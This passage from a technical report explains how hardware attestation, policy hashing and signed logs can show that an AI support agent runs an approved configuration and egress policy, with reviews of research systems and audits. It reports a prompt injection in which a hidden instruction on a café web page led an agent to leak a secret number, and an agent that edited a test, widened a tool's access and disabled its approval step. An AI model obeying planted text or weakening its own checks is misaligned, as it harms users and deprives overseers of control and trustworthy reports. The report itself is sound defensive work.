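| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The processor's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The retailer, or an auditor who has rebuilt the software |

One organisation can have several roles, so the ticket company could check the evidence itself. It could also use a service such as Microsoft Azure Attestation, which checks the evidence and returns a signed token. The sample token in Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances* is valid for eight hours, so a relying party that accepts such a token should also check when the service issued it.

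RFC 9334 separates the part of an attester that takes measurements from the part it measures, so a component does not normally measure itself. For example, a computer's permanent start-up code measures the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader then measures the operating-system kernel. OpenClaw's "attestation hash" lacks this separation.

### One exchange, step by step

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the simplest form of attestation as:

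σ = Sign_sk(Hash(Code), nonce)

Here sk is the hardware's secret signing key, and the nonce is the verifier's fresh random number. The retailer's evidence also has to cover the policy and the connection to the ticket system.

Suppose the agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud provider cannot read it. The processor uses AMD's version of this technology, SEV-SNP; Intel's equivalent is called TDX. The exchange goes like this:

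1. As the machine starts, the processor measures the software that the cloud provider's host computer loads into it. The host also supplies a hash of the policy, which the processor stores in a field called host data.
2. The ticket company sends the machine a nonce.
3. Software inside the machine creates a key pair and keeps the private key there. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and gives the result to the processor as "report data".
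4. The processor signs a report that contains the launch measurement, the host data, the report data and its own version numbers.
5. The machine sends the ticket company the report, the public key and the certificates for the processor's signing key.
6. The ticket company checks that the certificates lead to AMD's root certificate and that the signature is valid. It recomputes the report data from its nonce and the public key, then compares the launch measurement and host data with its reference values.
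7. If everything matches, the ticket company accepts requests from the agent only over connections that use this key.

The nonce prevents the reuse of an old report. The public key prevents the retailer from passing the check by forwarding the nonce to a correctly configured machine while another machine handles the tickets, because the machine handling the tickets would not have the private key. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the processor took the launch measurement when the machine started, perhaps weeks earlier.

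The ticket company can also withhold something the agent needs until the check succeeds. For instance, it could encrypt the agent's access credential with the public key from step 3, so that only the attested machine can use it. A machine with the wrong policy would then get no access.

### How a register records a sequence

Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers for measurements. Software cannot write a chosen value into one of these registers. It can only extend the register:

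new = H(old || measurement)

As in the formula for the root hash, || joins two values. The register normally starts at zero when the computer starts.

A toy function shows why the order of measurements matters. Suppose the register's new value is 3 × its old value + the measurement, the firewall's measurement is 5 and the proxy's is 7. If the computer loads the firewall first, the register goes from 0 to 5 and then to 22. If it loads the proxy first, the register goes from 0 to 7 and then to 26. Both orders load the same software, but in the second the proxy runs for a moment without the firewall, and a verifier can detect this from the final value.

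Unlike the toy function, a real hash cannot feasibly be run backwards. If the computer measures a hostile program before running it, the program cannot remove its own measurement, because it would have to find another measurement that brought the register back to the approved value. A hostile program that runs before anything has measured it is more dangerous, so each stage has to measure the next one before starting it.

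AMD's processor builds its launch measurement similarly. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the processor extends the value with each memory page the host loads, together with data about that page. Edgeless Systems makes Contrast, software for running attested containers on Kubernetes.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM does not collect measurements itself. Another component has to supply them, and an intruder who controlled that component could submit the approved hash for an unapproved program. The verifier therefore has to check the earlier measurements, which identify the component that supplied the later ones.

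### Binding the egress policy to the evidence

The open-source project Confidential Containers runs Kubernetes pods inside confidential virtual machines. It uses one general machine image for many workloads, so each workload's settings have to arrive separately. The project's *Init-Data* describes the file that carries them. The file includes a policy for the guest agent, a non-AI program inside the virtual machine that starts containers at the host's request.

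The retailer's current baseline, number 2, permits two destinations: the model endpoint and the ticket system. The retailer can put this list in the proxy's container image and permit only that image and the support agent's image. The main part of its Init-Data file could look like this, with placeholders for the image hashes:

```toml
version = "0.1.0"
algorithm = "sha256"

[data]
"policy.rego" = '''
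package agent_policy

default CreateContainerRequest := false
default ExecProcessRequest := false

CreateContainerRequest if {
  some storage in input.storages
  storage.source in {
    "registry.example/egress-proxy@sha256:PROXY-2",
    "registry.example/support-agent@sha256:AGENT-2"
  }
}
'''
```

The two "default" lines deny all requests to create a container or run a command inside one. The last rule makes an exception for the two approved images. A complete policy would also permit routine management requests. It would fix each container's start-up command and mounted files too, because otherwise the host might start the approved proxy with a different allowlist.

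Adding analytics.example to the allowlist changes the proxy image's hash, so the Init-Data file has to change to permit the new image, which changes the file's hash too. The host writes the file's hash into the host data field when it starts the machine, and the processor includes that field in every signed report. On AMD and Intel hardware, software inside the machine compares the file's hash with the field, and the pod does not start if they differ. On platforms with a virtual TPM, this software instead extends a register with the hash after the machine has started.

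The retailer has to get several details right:

- **Hash length.** AMD's field holds 32 bytes and Intel's holds 48. The *Initdata Specification* cuts off the end of a hash that is too long and adds zeros to one that is too short. SHA-256 fits AMD's field exactly.
- **Exact text.** The hash covers the file as written, not a canonical form like the one used for the retailer's baseline. The same settings in JSON and TOML give different hashes, so the ticket company needs the exact file.
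- **Secrets.** The host can read the file, which should therefore contain no passwords or keys.
- **Administrators' commands.** Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, a guide to the same system, warns against using the permissive default policy in production. At a minimum, operators have to block ExecProcessRequest, because a cluster administrator could otherwise run commands inside the pod and read its data.

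Kubernetes operators often deliver settings as a ConfigMap, a file that the cluster mounts into a container. Edgeless Systems acknowledges that Contrast's policy does not check the integrity of mounted ConfigMaps, so the host could replace an egress list delivered this way without changing the evidence. The host can also start Contrast's containers in any order or leave some out. If one of the retailer's containers set up the firewall, the agent might run without a firewall. Putting the firewall set-up in the machine's own image is safer because the launch measurement covers that image.

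Azure's confidential containers use the same AMD field to hold the SHA-256 hash of a similar policy. The host supplies the hash when it starts the virtual machine, and Microsoft says the hash cannot change during the machine's lifetime. The policy can cover a container's start-up command and environment variables as well as its image. The retailer could pass the egress list in the proxy's start-up command, so that any change to the list would change the policy's hash.

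Because the hash is fixed, the retailer has to start a new machine whenever it changes the list. This is less convenient than reloading a file, but it gives each machine one policy hash for as long as it runs. The proxy must not be able to change its list while running, because the list could then stop matching the hash.

### Measuring the policy and measuring its enforcer

The host supplies the policy hash, and the processor copies it into the report without interpreting it. A dishonest host could therefore supply the approved hash but start a modified guest agent that ignores the policy. The launch measurement would reveal the modified program, but it is not enough on its own either, because a genuine guest agent enforces whatever policy it receives, including one that allows everything.

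| | Launch measurement matches | Launch measurement differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy hash matches** | Approved software has the approved policy | Unknown software has the approved policy and may ignore it |
| **Policy hash differs** | Approved software is enforcing a different policy | The verifier recognises neither |

*Confidential Container Groups*, which describes the Parma design behind Azure's service, explains why the report needs the policy as well. The host can still start containers after the ticket company has checked the report. It could start the approved containers, wait for the ticket company to send confidential data, and then add a hostile container without changing the earlier launch measurement. With Parma, the guest agent checks each request against the policy, including requests to mount files, create containers or run commands. The report therefore covers the starting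 state and every later change that the policy permits.

Three components enforce the rules on the retailer's machine. The guest agent controls which containers can run, the firewall forces the support agent's traffic through the proxy, and the proxy applies the egress list. The launch measurement covers the guest agent and the firewall set-up. The host data covers the proxy, because the policy in the Init-Data file includes the hash of the proxy's image.

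### The retailer's proxy inside an attested machine

In the retailer's original design, the proxy runs outside the agent's sandbox, so an attestation report from the agent's machine might not cover it. The retailer could run the proxy in a second attested machine, but it would be simpler to run the agent and the proxy in separate containers on one attested machine.

The agent's container must have no permission to change the firewall or read the proxy's private key. The two containers still share a kernel, so an agent that broke out of its container might be able to do both. The retailer should keep its cloud provider's firewall as a second barrier, even though the report does not cover it.

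Before the first exchange, the ticket company needs all of these values:

| Value needed in advance | Where it appears in the evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's root certificate and list of revoked keys | The certificates sent with the report | AMD |
| The oldest acceptable firmware and microcode versions | The report's version numbers | The ticket company, using AMD's security notices |
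| The rule that debug mode must be off | A setting in the report | The ticket company |
| The expected launch measurement | The launch measurement | The retailer, or an auditor who rebuilds the machine image |
| The exact Init-Data file and its hash | The host data | The retailer |
| The hashes and contents of the proxy and agent images | The hashes are in the Init-Data file | The retailer, or an auditor who rebuilds the images |
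| The approved egress list | Inside the proxy image | The retailer, in signed baseline 2 |
| The way to combine the nonce and public key | The report data | Both companies, in their agreed protocol |

The nonce and public key are not in the table because the ticket company creates the nonce for each exchange and the machine creates its key at start-up.

If the retailer supplied only a launch measurement and a policy hash, a match would show that the machine runs what the retailer chose, but that might be a proxy that ignores its own allowlist. So the ticket company, or an auditor it trusts, should also review the source code, rebuild the images and confirm that the hashes match.

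The two companies need a procedure for changes. If the retailer starts a machine with baseline 3 before sending the new reference values, the ticket company will refuse its requests. The agent runs on two machines, so the ticket company has to check a separate report from each.

This evidence does not cover the model, which runs on the model company's servers. Attestation can cover the model only if the model runs inside the attested machine, as it does in two research systems.

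### CORDE's attested agent and disclosure log

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, which runs an agent and its language model in one confidential virtual machine. Before user data leaves the machine, CORDE has to record the exact data, its recipient and the stated reason for sending it in a log that the user can read. The log shows what the agent sent, even to destinations that an allowlist permits.

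In a demonstration, a user gave the agent a secret reference number and told the agent not to share it. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to put the number in a web address and open that address, and the agent did so. Its answer mentioned only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the user could see the number in the log.

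CORDE uses Init-Data to bind each container's image hash, start-up command and mounts to the machine's signed report. The model needs a further step, because the machine downloads its weights separately. The researchers used Qwen3-32B, an open model whose weights take up more than 60 gigabytes. When the machine starts:

1. A loader reads the expected hashes of the model's files from the attested container image.
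2. It downloads the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), hashes them and compares the results.
3. A separate component checks that the graphics processor (GPU) is genuine and running in its confidential mode.
4. The software that runs the model, vLLM, starts only if these checks succeed.

A user who checks the machine's report can therefore trust that the loader checked the model. If the model company offered such a service, the retailer could record a hash of the weights in its baseline instead of a model name, and would notice if the model were silently replaced.

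*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the GPU check works for NVIDIA's hardware. The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns signed measurements. The virtual machine checks the certificates behind the signature and uses NVIDIA's online service to check whether any have been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware and compares every measurement with them.

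CORDE's log runs in a separate attested environment. The user has to know in advance the measurement of the agent's machine, the measurement of the log service and the log's public key. The user needs the key because a dishonest provider could run two copies of the genuine log software, record disclosures in one and show the user the other. Both copies would have the right measurement, but each creates its own key. The agent's machine reports which log key it uses, and the user accepts only records from the log with that key.

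The log numbers each user's entries so that missing records can be detected. When a user requests their entries, the log signs the user's fresh nonce together with the latest number. If that number is 40, the user should receive entries 1 to 40, and a missing or changed entry makes the check fail.

Shiina and colleagues measured the delay on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated online services. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 seconds without it, an increase of 0.44 per cent. The average task needed about 19 log entries, each taking about 43 milliseconds. The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. If a service finished the same tasks in a tenth of the time, the log would add about 5 per cent to the time.

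The comparison system also ran in a confidential virtual machine, so the 0.44 per cent excludes the overhead of confidential computing itself. Schambach and colleagues measured that overhead with an eight-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA H200 GPU. They report a throughput overhead of 62.8 per cent when the machine handled one request at a time and 35.0 per cent when it handled 64 at once.

Shiina and colleagues tested the log by comparing it with the 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services, and every request had a matching entry. When they deliberately made the log fail, the agent's outgoing requests stopped too. They describe these tests as evidence that the controls work, not as a formal proof. Users still have to trust parts of the software that the automatic code checker does not cover, including vLLM.

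### Attestable Audits and the link between a test and a live model

A company might test one model and then deploy another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for users to confirm that the model answering them is the one that received a published test score. The developer does not have to reveal the weights, and the auditor does not have to show the developer the test questions.

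The system has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** This optional stage makes a smaller version of the model by storing its weights less precisely. The attested environment signs the hashes of the original and the smaller version, so others can confirm that one came from the other.
2. **Audit.** The environment creates a key pair and attests to the public key. The developer uses that key to send the encrypted model, and the auditor uses it to send the encrypted test code and data. The environment runs the test in an internal sandbox, then signs a statement containing the hashes of the model, code and data together with the score. It publishes the statement in a public log.
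3. **Use.** A new environment downloads the signed statement and loads the model. If the model's hash does not match, the environment stops. Otherwise it answers the user's prompt and signs a record that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments without GPU access. Schnabl and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

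| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| 4 cores without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| 8 cores without an enclave, at the enclave machine's hourly price | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| GPU without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary four-core machine but was only about 10 per cent slower. Most of the extra cost came from renting a larger machine, because part of it has to stay outside the enclave. The paper's summary gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the figures in the table give that ratio for the ordinary four-core machine and a ratio of about 48 for the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they did not build one.

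A compressed model's score may also differ from the original's. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4 per cent, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The researchers attribute the gap to the lower precision and a difference in how much text each set-up could process. A developer who audits the compressed version and deploys the original can prove how the two are related, but the published score is for the compressed version.

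The retailer could adapt the audit stage for its egress tests. An attested machine would run the test script and sign the results along with hashes of the baseline and the script. The ticket company could then confirm that the live machine has the configuration that passed. The signed results would show which requests failed from inside the machine, but the ticket company would still need the canary server's log to confirm that nothing got out.

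## Judging what the attestation evidence proves

Suppose the ticket company checks a report from the retailer's machine, and the signature, launch measurement and policy hash are all correct. The machine could still be running hostile code. Reviewers found this weakness in a system that Meta built for WhatsApp.

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features such as message summaries in confidential virtual machines, so that even Meta should be unable to read the messages. It uses the same AMD technology as the retailer. The security company Trail of Bits put 12 weeks of work into reviewing it before launch. The company's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains how attackers could have used several of them. Meta fully fixed 16 issues before launch,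 partly fixed four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

### Does the measurement cover changes after start-up?

In Meta's system, the virtual machine read files of environment variables after the processor took the launch measurement. Someone inside Meta could have added the variable LD_PRELOAD, which makes a program load extra code when it starts, and that code could have copied every message to another server. The attestation report would still have passed the check. Trail of Bits found a similar gap in the ACPI tables, which the host computer supplies to describe the virtual machine's hardware. A hostile host could have described a fake device with access to protected memory.

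Meta now rejects LD_PRELOAD and other dangerous variables, and a custom bootloader verifies the ACPI tables. Trail of Bits' general rule is that developers must measure each piece of data a machine loads or treat it as potentially hostile. The assessor can apply this rule by asking the retailer to list every file, variable and remote setting that its machine reads after launch, and to name the measured program that checks each one.

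Attestation evidence is harder to judge when agents can edit their own tools. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. If none of these edits requires a restart, the launch measurement stays the same.

The best remedy is to make the whole configuration read-only inside the machine, as the egress list already is. Every change, including urgent ones, would then require a restart. If some settings have to change while the agent runs, a measured program that the agent cannot control should hash them again for each report. The retailer would have to build and review that program, and hourly reports would still miss a change that someone reverses before the next report.

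### Does the egress firewall sit inside the attested machine?

The report does not cover the retailer's second barrier, its cloud provider's firewall, so it would be the same whether that firewall was on or off.

To check whether the attestation covers a rule, the retailer can ask which value in the next report would change if someone deleted that rule. If the retailer cannot name one, the attestation does not cover the rule.

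The retailer brought its proxy within the boundary by moving it into the attested machine. If the ticket company objects to the proxy sharing a kernel with the agent, the retailer can run the proxy in a second attested machine. The ticket company then has to check two kinds of machine and confirm that the agent's machine can send traffic only to the attested proxy.

The cloud firewall has to stay outside the attested machine, because its purpose is to work even if that machine fails. The assessor can check the firewall using the cloud provider's log of rule changes and a connection test. The retailer administers the firewall but should be unable to edit the provider's log. This check requires little more than staff time and read access to the log, but the ticket company has to trust the cloud provider.

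### Do the reports cover every instance and route?

A valid report shows that one correctly configured machine exists, but not that the retailer has no others. The assessor therefore needs a list of machines from a source other than the reports. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a working paper on audit evidence for AI agents, makes the same point about logs. A monitor can check that they are complete only if an independent source defines which events to expect.

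The cloud provider's billing records are a good source because they list each machine and the hours it ran. The ticket company's own access log also shows which key was used for each request. If the company accepts only keys that come with a valid attestation report, an unattested machine cannot read tickets directly.

Data can still leave by other routes. For example, a retailer employee could export cases through an ordinary login and give them to a different AI system. The assessor should list every credential that can read the same tickets and check which ones belong to attested machines. This check might take a day or two each quarter.

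The hardware's location matters too, because according to Trail of Bits, AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP does not fully cover advanced physical attacks. Meta had to add controls on which processors WhatsApp should trust, and now publishes the identities of its authorised host computers in external logs. The ticket company could likewise accept reports only from processors that the cloud provider confirms are in its data centres.

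### Could the measured system alter its own report?

A program can compare hashes without producing independent evidence. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes checks for agents that send requests to other organisations. Before an agent's model runs, ATI compares the model, one selected tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values.

Nguyen and Husain tested ATI in a simulation with five language models and planned 75 trials for each attack. The comparisons stopped every attempt to swap the model, replace the tool or edit the prompt. Without defences, every model swap succeeded because the substitute model did the work, while tool replacement failed in 79 per cent of trials and prompt editing in 27 per cent because the model refused to cooperate.

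These comparisons run in the same process as the agent and produce no signed report. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the comparisons cannot withstand an attacker who controls the machine. In the simulation, the checks run only once, when a request first enters the group of organisations. The tool check matches module and function names, so it would probably miss a change to a function's code if the names stayed the same.

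With the software package that Nguyen and Husain released, the organisation that runs an agent writes the approved values into the agent's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token. If the retailer used this package, the ticket company could do the comparison itself, but both the approved values and the report would come from the retailer. An intruder who controlled the retailer's machine could sign the approved prompt hash while running a different prompt. The published attack results come from the simulation, so they do not show how well the package works.

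| Event on the retailer's machine | Comparison inside the agent's process | Report signed by the agent's machine | Report signed by the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer edits the system prompt by mistake | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it if the measured image or policy fixes the prompt |
| An intruder starts altered software that always reports the approved hash | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, because the launch measurement or image hash changes |
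| An intruder takes over approved software while it runs | Can miss it | Can miss it | Can miss it, because the launch values stay the same |

Even a report signed by the processor can contain a value that the verifier should not accept without checking it elsewhere. AMD's firmware puts its own patch level in the report, and WhatsApp originally relied on that value. An attacker who had compromised old firmware could have reported a newer patch level. WhatsApp now checks the patch level in the AMD-signed certificate for the processor's key, and the ticket company should do the same.

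WhatsApp's reports also lacked a fresh random value from the user's device. An attacker who stole a single report and the matching encryption keys could have used them indefinitely to pose as a genuine server. Fixing these problems doesn't require new hardware, but someone has to know to look for them. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, which means feeding a system false or malformed inputs to see whether it rejects them. The ticket company could start by sending its own verifier an old report and one with a false patch level.

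Logs have the same weakness because hashing protects false entries as well as true ones. According to Brömme, investigators of OpenAI's July 2026 incident documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. The retailer can reduce this risk by logging connections at the proxy, where the agent cannot edit the entries.

### Can the verifier reproduce the reference values?

To avoid relying on the retailer's reference values, the assessor has to rebuild the retailer's images from reviewed source code and get the same hashes. Two builds of the same code often differ, for example because the build tool inserts the current time or downloads a newer library. Trail of Bits found that outside researchers could not fully reproduce Meta's machine images, and said full reproducibility was still difficult after Meta had made progress.

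The retailer can pin the version of every library and tool, remove timestamps, and give the assessor the complete build instructions. Most of this work is needed only once, but someone has to rebuild the image for each release.

Independent review of the code takes more work. NCC Group (2025), another security company, spent 115 person-days on its own review of WhatsApp's system. The retailer's system is much smaller and uses general components that others may already have reviewed, so reviewing it should take far less time.

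If the assessor cannot reproduce an image, the retailer can provide a signed record of the source code and build system that produced it. The assessor then has to trust the build system.

A public log of approved images adds a different protection. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that any attempt to weaken the system's confidentiality either make the system stop or become publicly discoverable. If WhatsApp accepts only logged images, Meta cannot secretly give one user a special version. NCC Group's review covered proofs of log inclusion for prompts as well as machine images. A log entry shows that an image exists, but someone still has to examine the image.

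### Does a hash reveal enough to judge a confidential policy?

With only a hash, the ticket company can tell that the egress policy is the same as yesterday, but not whether it permits two destinations or the whole internet. Brömme recommends publishing hashes and keeping sensitive records in controlled storage, but adds that meaningful verification still requires access to the originals. Someone outside the retailer therefore has to examine the policy.

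| Method | What the ticket company learns | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer discloses only the network policy | Every permitted destination | The retailer reveals its suppliers |
| An auditor reads the policy and signs a statement that includes its hash | The auditor's opinion of that exact policy | A fee for each new version |
| The assessor reads the policy at the retailer's office | Whatever the assessor may report | Travel, supervision and an agreement on publication |
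| A program in an attested machine reads the policy and returns yes or no | The answer to one agreed question | Both companies have to review the program |

The retailer should choose the first method for its current policy. The list has only two entries, and one is the ticket company itself. For a system prompt that contains trade secrets, an auditor or a visit would be better.

AI companies have begun to use visits for more sensitive material. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols include a secure on-site environment, a process for disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The retailer would need a much simpler agreement, but it should cover the same points.

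The last method resembles the audit stage of *Attestable Audits*. For example, the program could check that every destination in the policy is on a list the ticket company accepts. It would miss any problem the check did not cover.

### New, overlapping and withdrawn reference values

Every approved change to an image or policy creates a new reference value. If the retailer released a new version every two weeks, it would make six or seven releases in 90 days. If rebuilding each one and reviewing the differences took a working day, the assessor would spend about a week per quarter on updates. Urgent security fixes would add to this.

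During a staged rollout, the retailer moves a few machines to the new version first, so two versions are valid at once. Suppose the machine image, the proxy image and the agent image all change in the same release. If the verifier accepted the old or new hash for each image separately, it would permit 2³ = 8 combinations, although the retailer had approved only two. The verifier should store each release as a complete set of hashes, with the dates when it starts and stops accepting that set.

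An old version with a known flaw still produces a genuine report, so the verifier has to reject it explicitly. Trail of Bits mentions published attacks that extract encryption keys from old versions of AMD's firmware. WhatsApp's minimum patch levels are in the app's source code, so Meta probably has to update the app to raise them. The ticket company can keep its minimums on its own server and change them immediately. If it relies on tokens from an attestation service, it also has to cancel existing tokens, because an eight-hour token could keep a withdrawn version in use until the token expires.

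If the retailer discovers a serious flaw in a version on day 60 and withdraws it, the reports from the first 59 days still show which machines ran that version. But the assessor can no longer treat a match with that version as evidence that the egress restriction worked.

### What model providers expose to customers

Even complete evidence about the retailer's machines doesn't cover the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI systems while they run, including attestation that a particular model produced an answer inside a trusted execution environment. It found that none of the four providers examined offered this through its model service. The entries come from provider documentation saved on 22 May 2026, and the one for OpenAI is already out of date.

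| Provider | Confidential computing for customers' own software | Attestation of the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not covered | In a closed test, November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Not covered | None documented in May 2026 |
| Google | Confidential virtual machines and an attestation service | None through its Vertex AI model service in May 2026 |
| AWS | Nitro Enclaves | None through its Bedrock model service in May 2026 |

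On 25 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the service processes encrypted prompts in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, notes in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, price or launch date. It is therefore unclear whether customers will receive a hash of the model or only evidence that the hardware keeps their data private.

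OpenAI's Private Safety Processing service looks for misuse without letting staff read customers' prompts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes commitments about access to customers' content but no attestation of the model or its settings. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* includes attestation of the running workload among the guarantees a provider should offer, but it is a design document, so the retailer cannot use it to check Claude.

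The assessor may also find signatures that look like attestation. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning text, and Google attaches a similar signature. When a customer sends the text back, the provider can confirm that its own model wrote it. Ansari points out that an outsider cannot use these signatures to verify where an answer came from.

Attested AI services exist elsewhere. WhatsApp's app checks Meta's machines before sending them messages, and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) includes a guide to that check. Some smaller hosting companies, such as Phala, also sell attested services. According to Phala's *Private Inference*, each response comes with a receipt, and customers can obtain an attestation report. The retailer could switch to such a host if it offered a suitable model.

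Ansari expects large providers could offer attested inference within two to three years, and argues that product decisions are holding it back more than missing technology is. OpenAI's test supports that view. Until the retailer's provider offers something similar, the assessor should record the model's identity as the provider's own claim, supported at most by statistical tests.

### A 90-day assessment

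Suppose the retailer grows and runs the agent on 40 attested instances from 1 January to 31 March 2027. Each instance sends the ticket company a fresh report every hour, on the hour. The assessor expects 40 × 24 × 90 = 86,400 reports over the 90 days.

In this invented case, the retailer approves two releases, P and Q. HASH-P and HASH-Q stand for their launch measurements and policy hashes. The retailer moves 20 instances from P to Q at the start of 2 March and the other 20 a day later.

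| Result | Reports |
|---|---|
| HASH-P, approved | 57,648 |
| HASH-Q, approved | 28,319 |
| HASH-X, unexplained | 1 |
| Missing | 432 |
| Total expected | 86,400 |

The ticket company received 99.5 per cent of the reports. The assessor sorts the 432 missing reports by instance and time and finds that they all come from 24 instances, each missing all 18 reports from 18:00 on 13 February to 11:00 on 14 February. The other 16 instances have no gaps, so coverage during those 18 hours was only 40 per cent. If the missing reports were scattered at random, each instance would lack about 11, mostly single hours on different days.

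The assessor then checks whether the keys changed. Each instance creates a new key when it starts, so two reports with the same key show that the instance did not restart between them and that its launch measurement and policy hash stayed the same. The 24 instances returned with new keys, so they had restarted at least once and could have run anything during the gap. If they had returned with their old keys, a fault in the reporting system would have been the likely cause, and the gap would matter much less.

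The retailer says it was moving the instances to new hardware. The assessor asks the cloud provider for its traffic records, which could show whether the 24 machines contacted unapproved destinations, but the provider kept none for February.

HASH-X appears in a single report from instance 31, at 03:00 on 20 March. The reports at 02:00 and 04:00 contain HASH-Q, so the unknown configuration ran for less than two hours. Nobody could feasibly invent a different machine image and policy file that give HASH-X, so the retailer could explain the configuration by producing the originals, but it cannot find them.

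The ticket company's server accepts a key only after a report with an approved hash and blocks the key after two missed reports. The access log shows no exceptions, so neither the unknown configuration on instance 31 nor any unreported software on the 24 instances could have read tickets with the agent's access.

Finally, the assessor ran connection tests on five instances with HASH-P in January and five with HASH-Q in March. Permitted requests succeeded, and the expected controls blocked all the forbidden ones. These results are also evidence about the other instances with either hash, because instances with the same hash started with the same proxy and policy. The results do not extend to the cloud firewall, whose rules could differ between instances.

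The retailer would like to announce that its agent "ran in the approved configuration 99.5 per cent of the time". That would be wrong, because the figure counts reports received, including the one with HASH-X. The strongest conclusion that the evidence supports is longer:

> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, the 40 listed instances started with approved software and an approved egress policy, with the following exceptions. There is no evidence of what 24 instances ran for part or all of the 19 hours between their reports at 17:00 on 13 February and 12:00 on 14 February. Instance 31 ran an unexplained configuration for less than two hours on 20 March. Other restarts left gaps of up to an hour in the evidence. The egress restriction blocked every forbidden request in tests of ten instances, five under each approved release. The ticket system accepted the agent's requests only from instances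 that had shown an approved configuration within the previous two hours. The evidence does not identify the model that answered the agent's requests, and it does not rule out an attack on approved software after it started.

When 18 hourly reports in a row are missing, the last report before the gap and the first one after it are 19 hours apart.

### Whether signed logs and outside tests are enough

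The ticket company could have asked for much less. The retailer could have signed its drift-detection log, sent the log's latest hash-chain value to an outside account every hour, and let the assessor run unannounced connection tests. This would have revealed most ordinary mistakes, such as a forgotten rule or an old policy on one machine. The tests would also have shown what the network actually blocks.

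Hardware evidence is expensive to build and review, and can create false confidence. Meta's specialists designed their system for this purpose, and Trail of Bits still found eight serious problems. A smaller company that copied the design without a comparable review could easily produce reports that pass every check but prove little.

The case for hardware evidence is that the operator might be dishonest. The retailer could put false entries in its signed log, or apply the strict policy only to the few machines it expects the assessor to test. Hourly reports signed by each machine's processor make both much harder, provided the ticket company refuses requests from machines without a report.

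| What the ticket company wants to guard against | Suitable evidence | Whom it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by an honest retailer | Signed logs and connection tests after each change | The retailer |
| A dishonest employee | The same, with log values stored outside the retailer and unannounced tests | The retailer's managers and its logging software |
| A retailer that would gain from a looser policy | Processor-signed reports from every instance, reproducible images and unannounced tests | The processor's manufacturer, the cloud provider and the reviewers |
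| An operator with a state's resources | None of these is enough alone | – |

The last row follows Ansari, who found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state-level operator. Such an operator might own the servers and have the skills to attack the processors directly.

For a retailer's support agent that handles parcel enquiries, signed logs and unannounced tests are probably enough, because the retailer gains little from a looser egress policy and could lose its contract by lying about it. Hardware evidence is worth its cost when the operator could profit from the data it promises to protect, or when a leak would do serious harm before anyone noticed.
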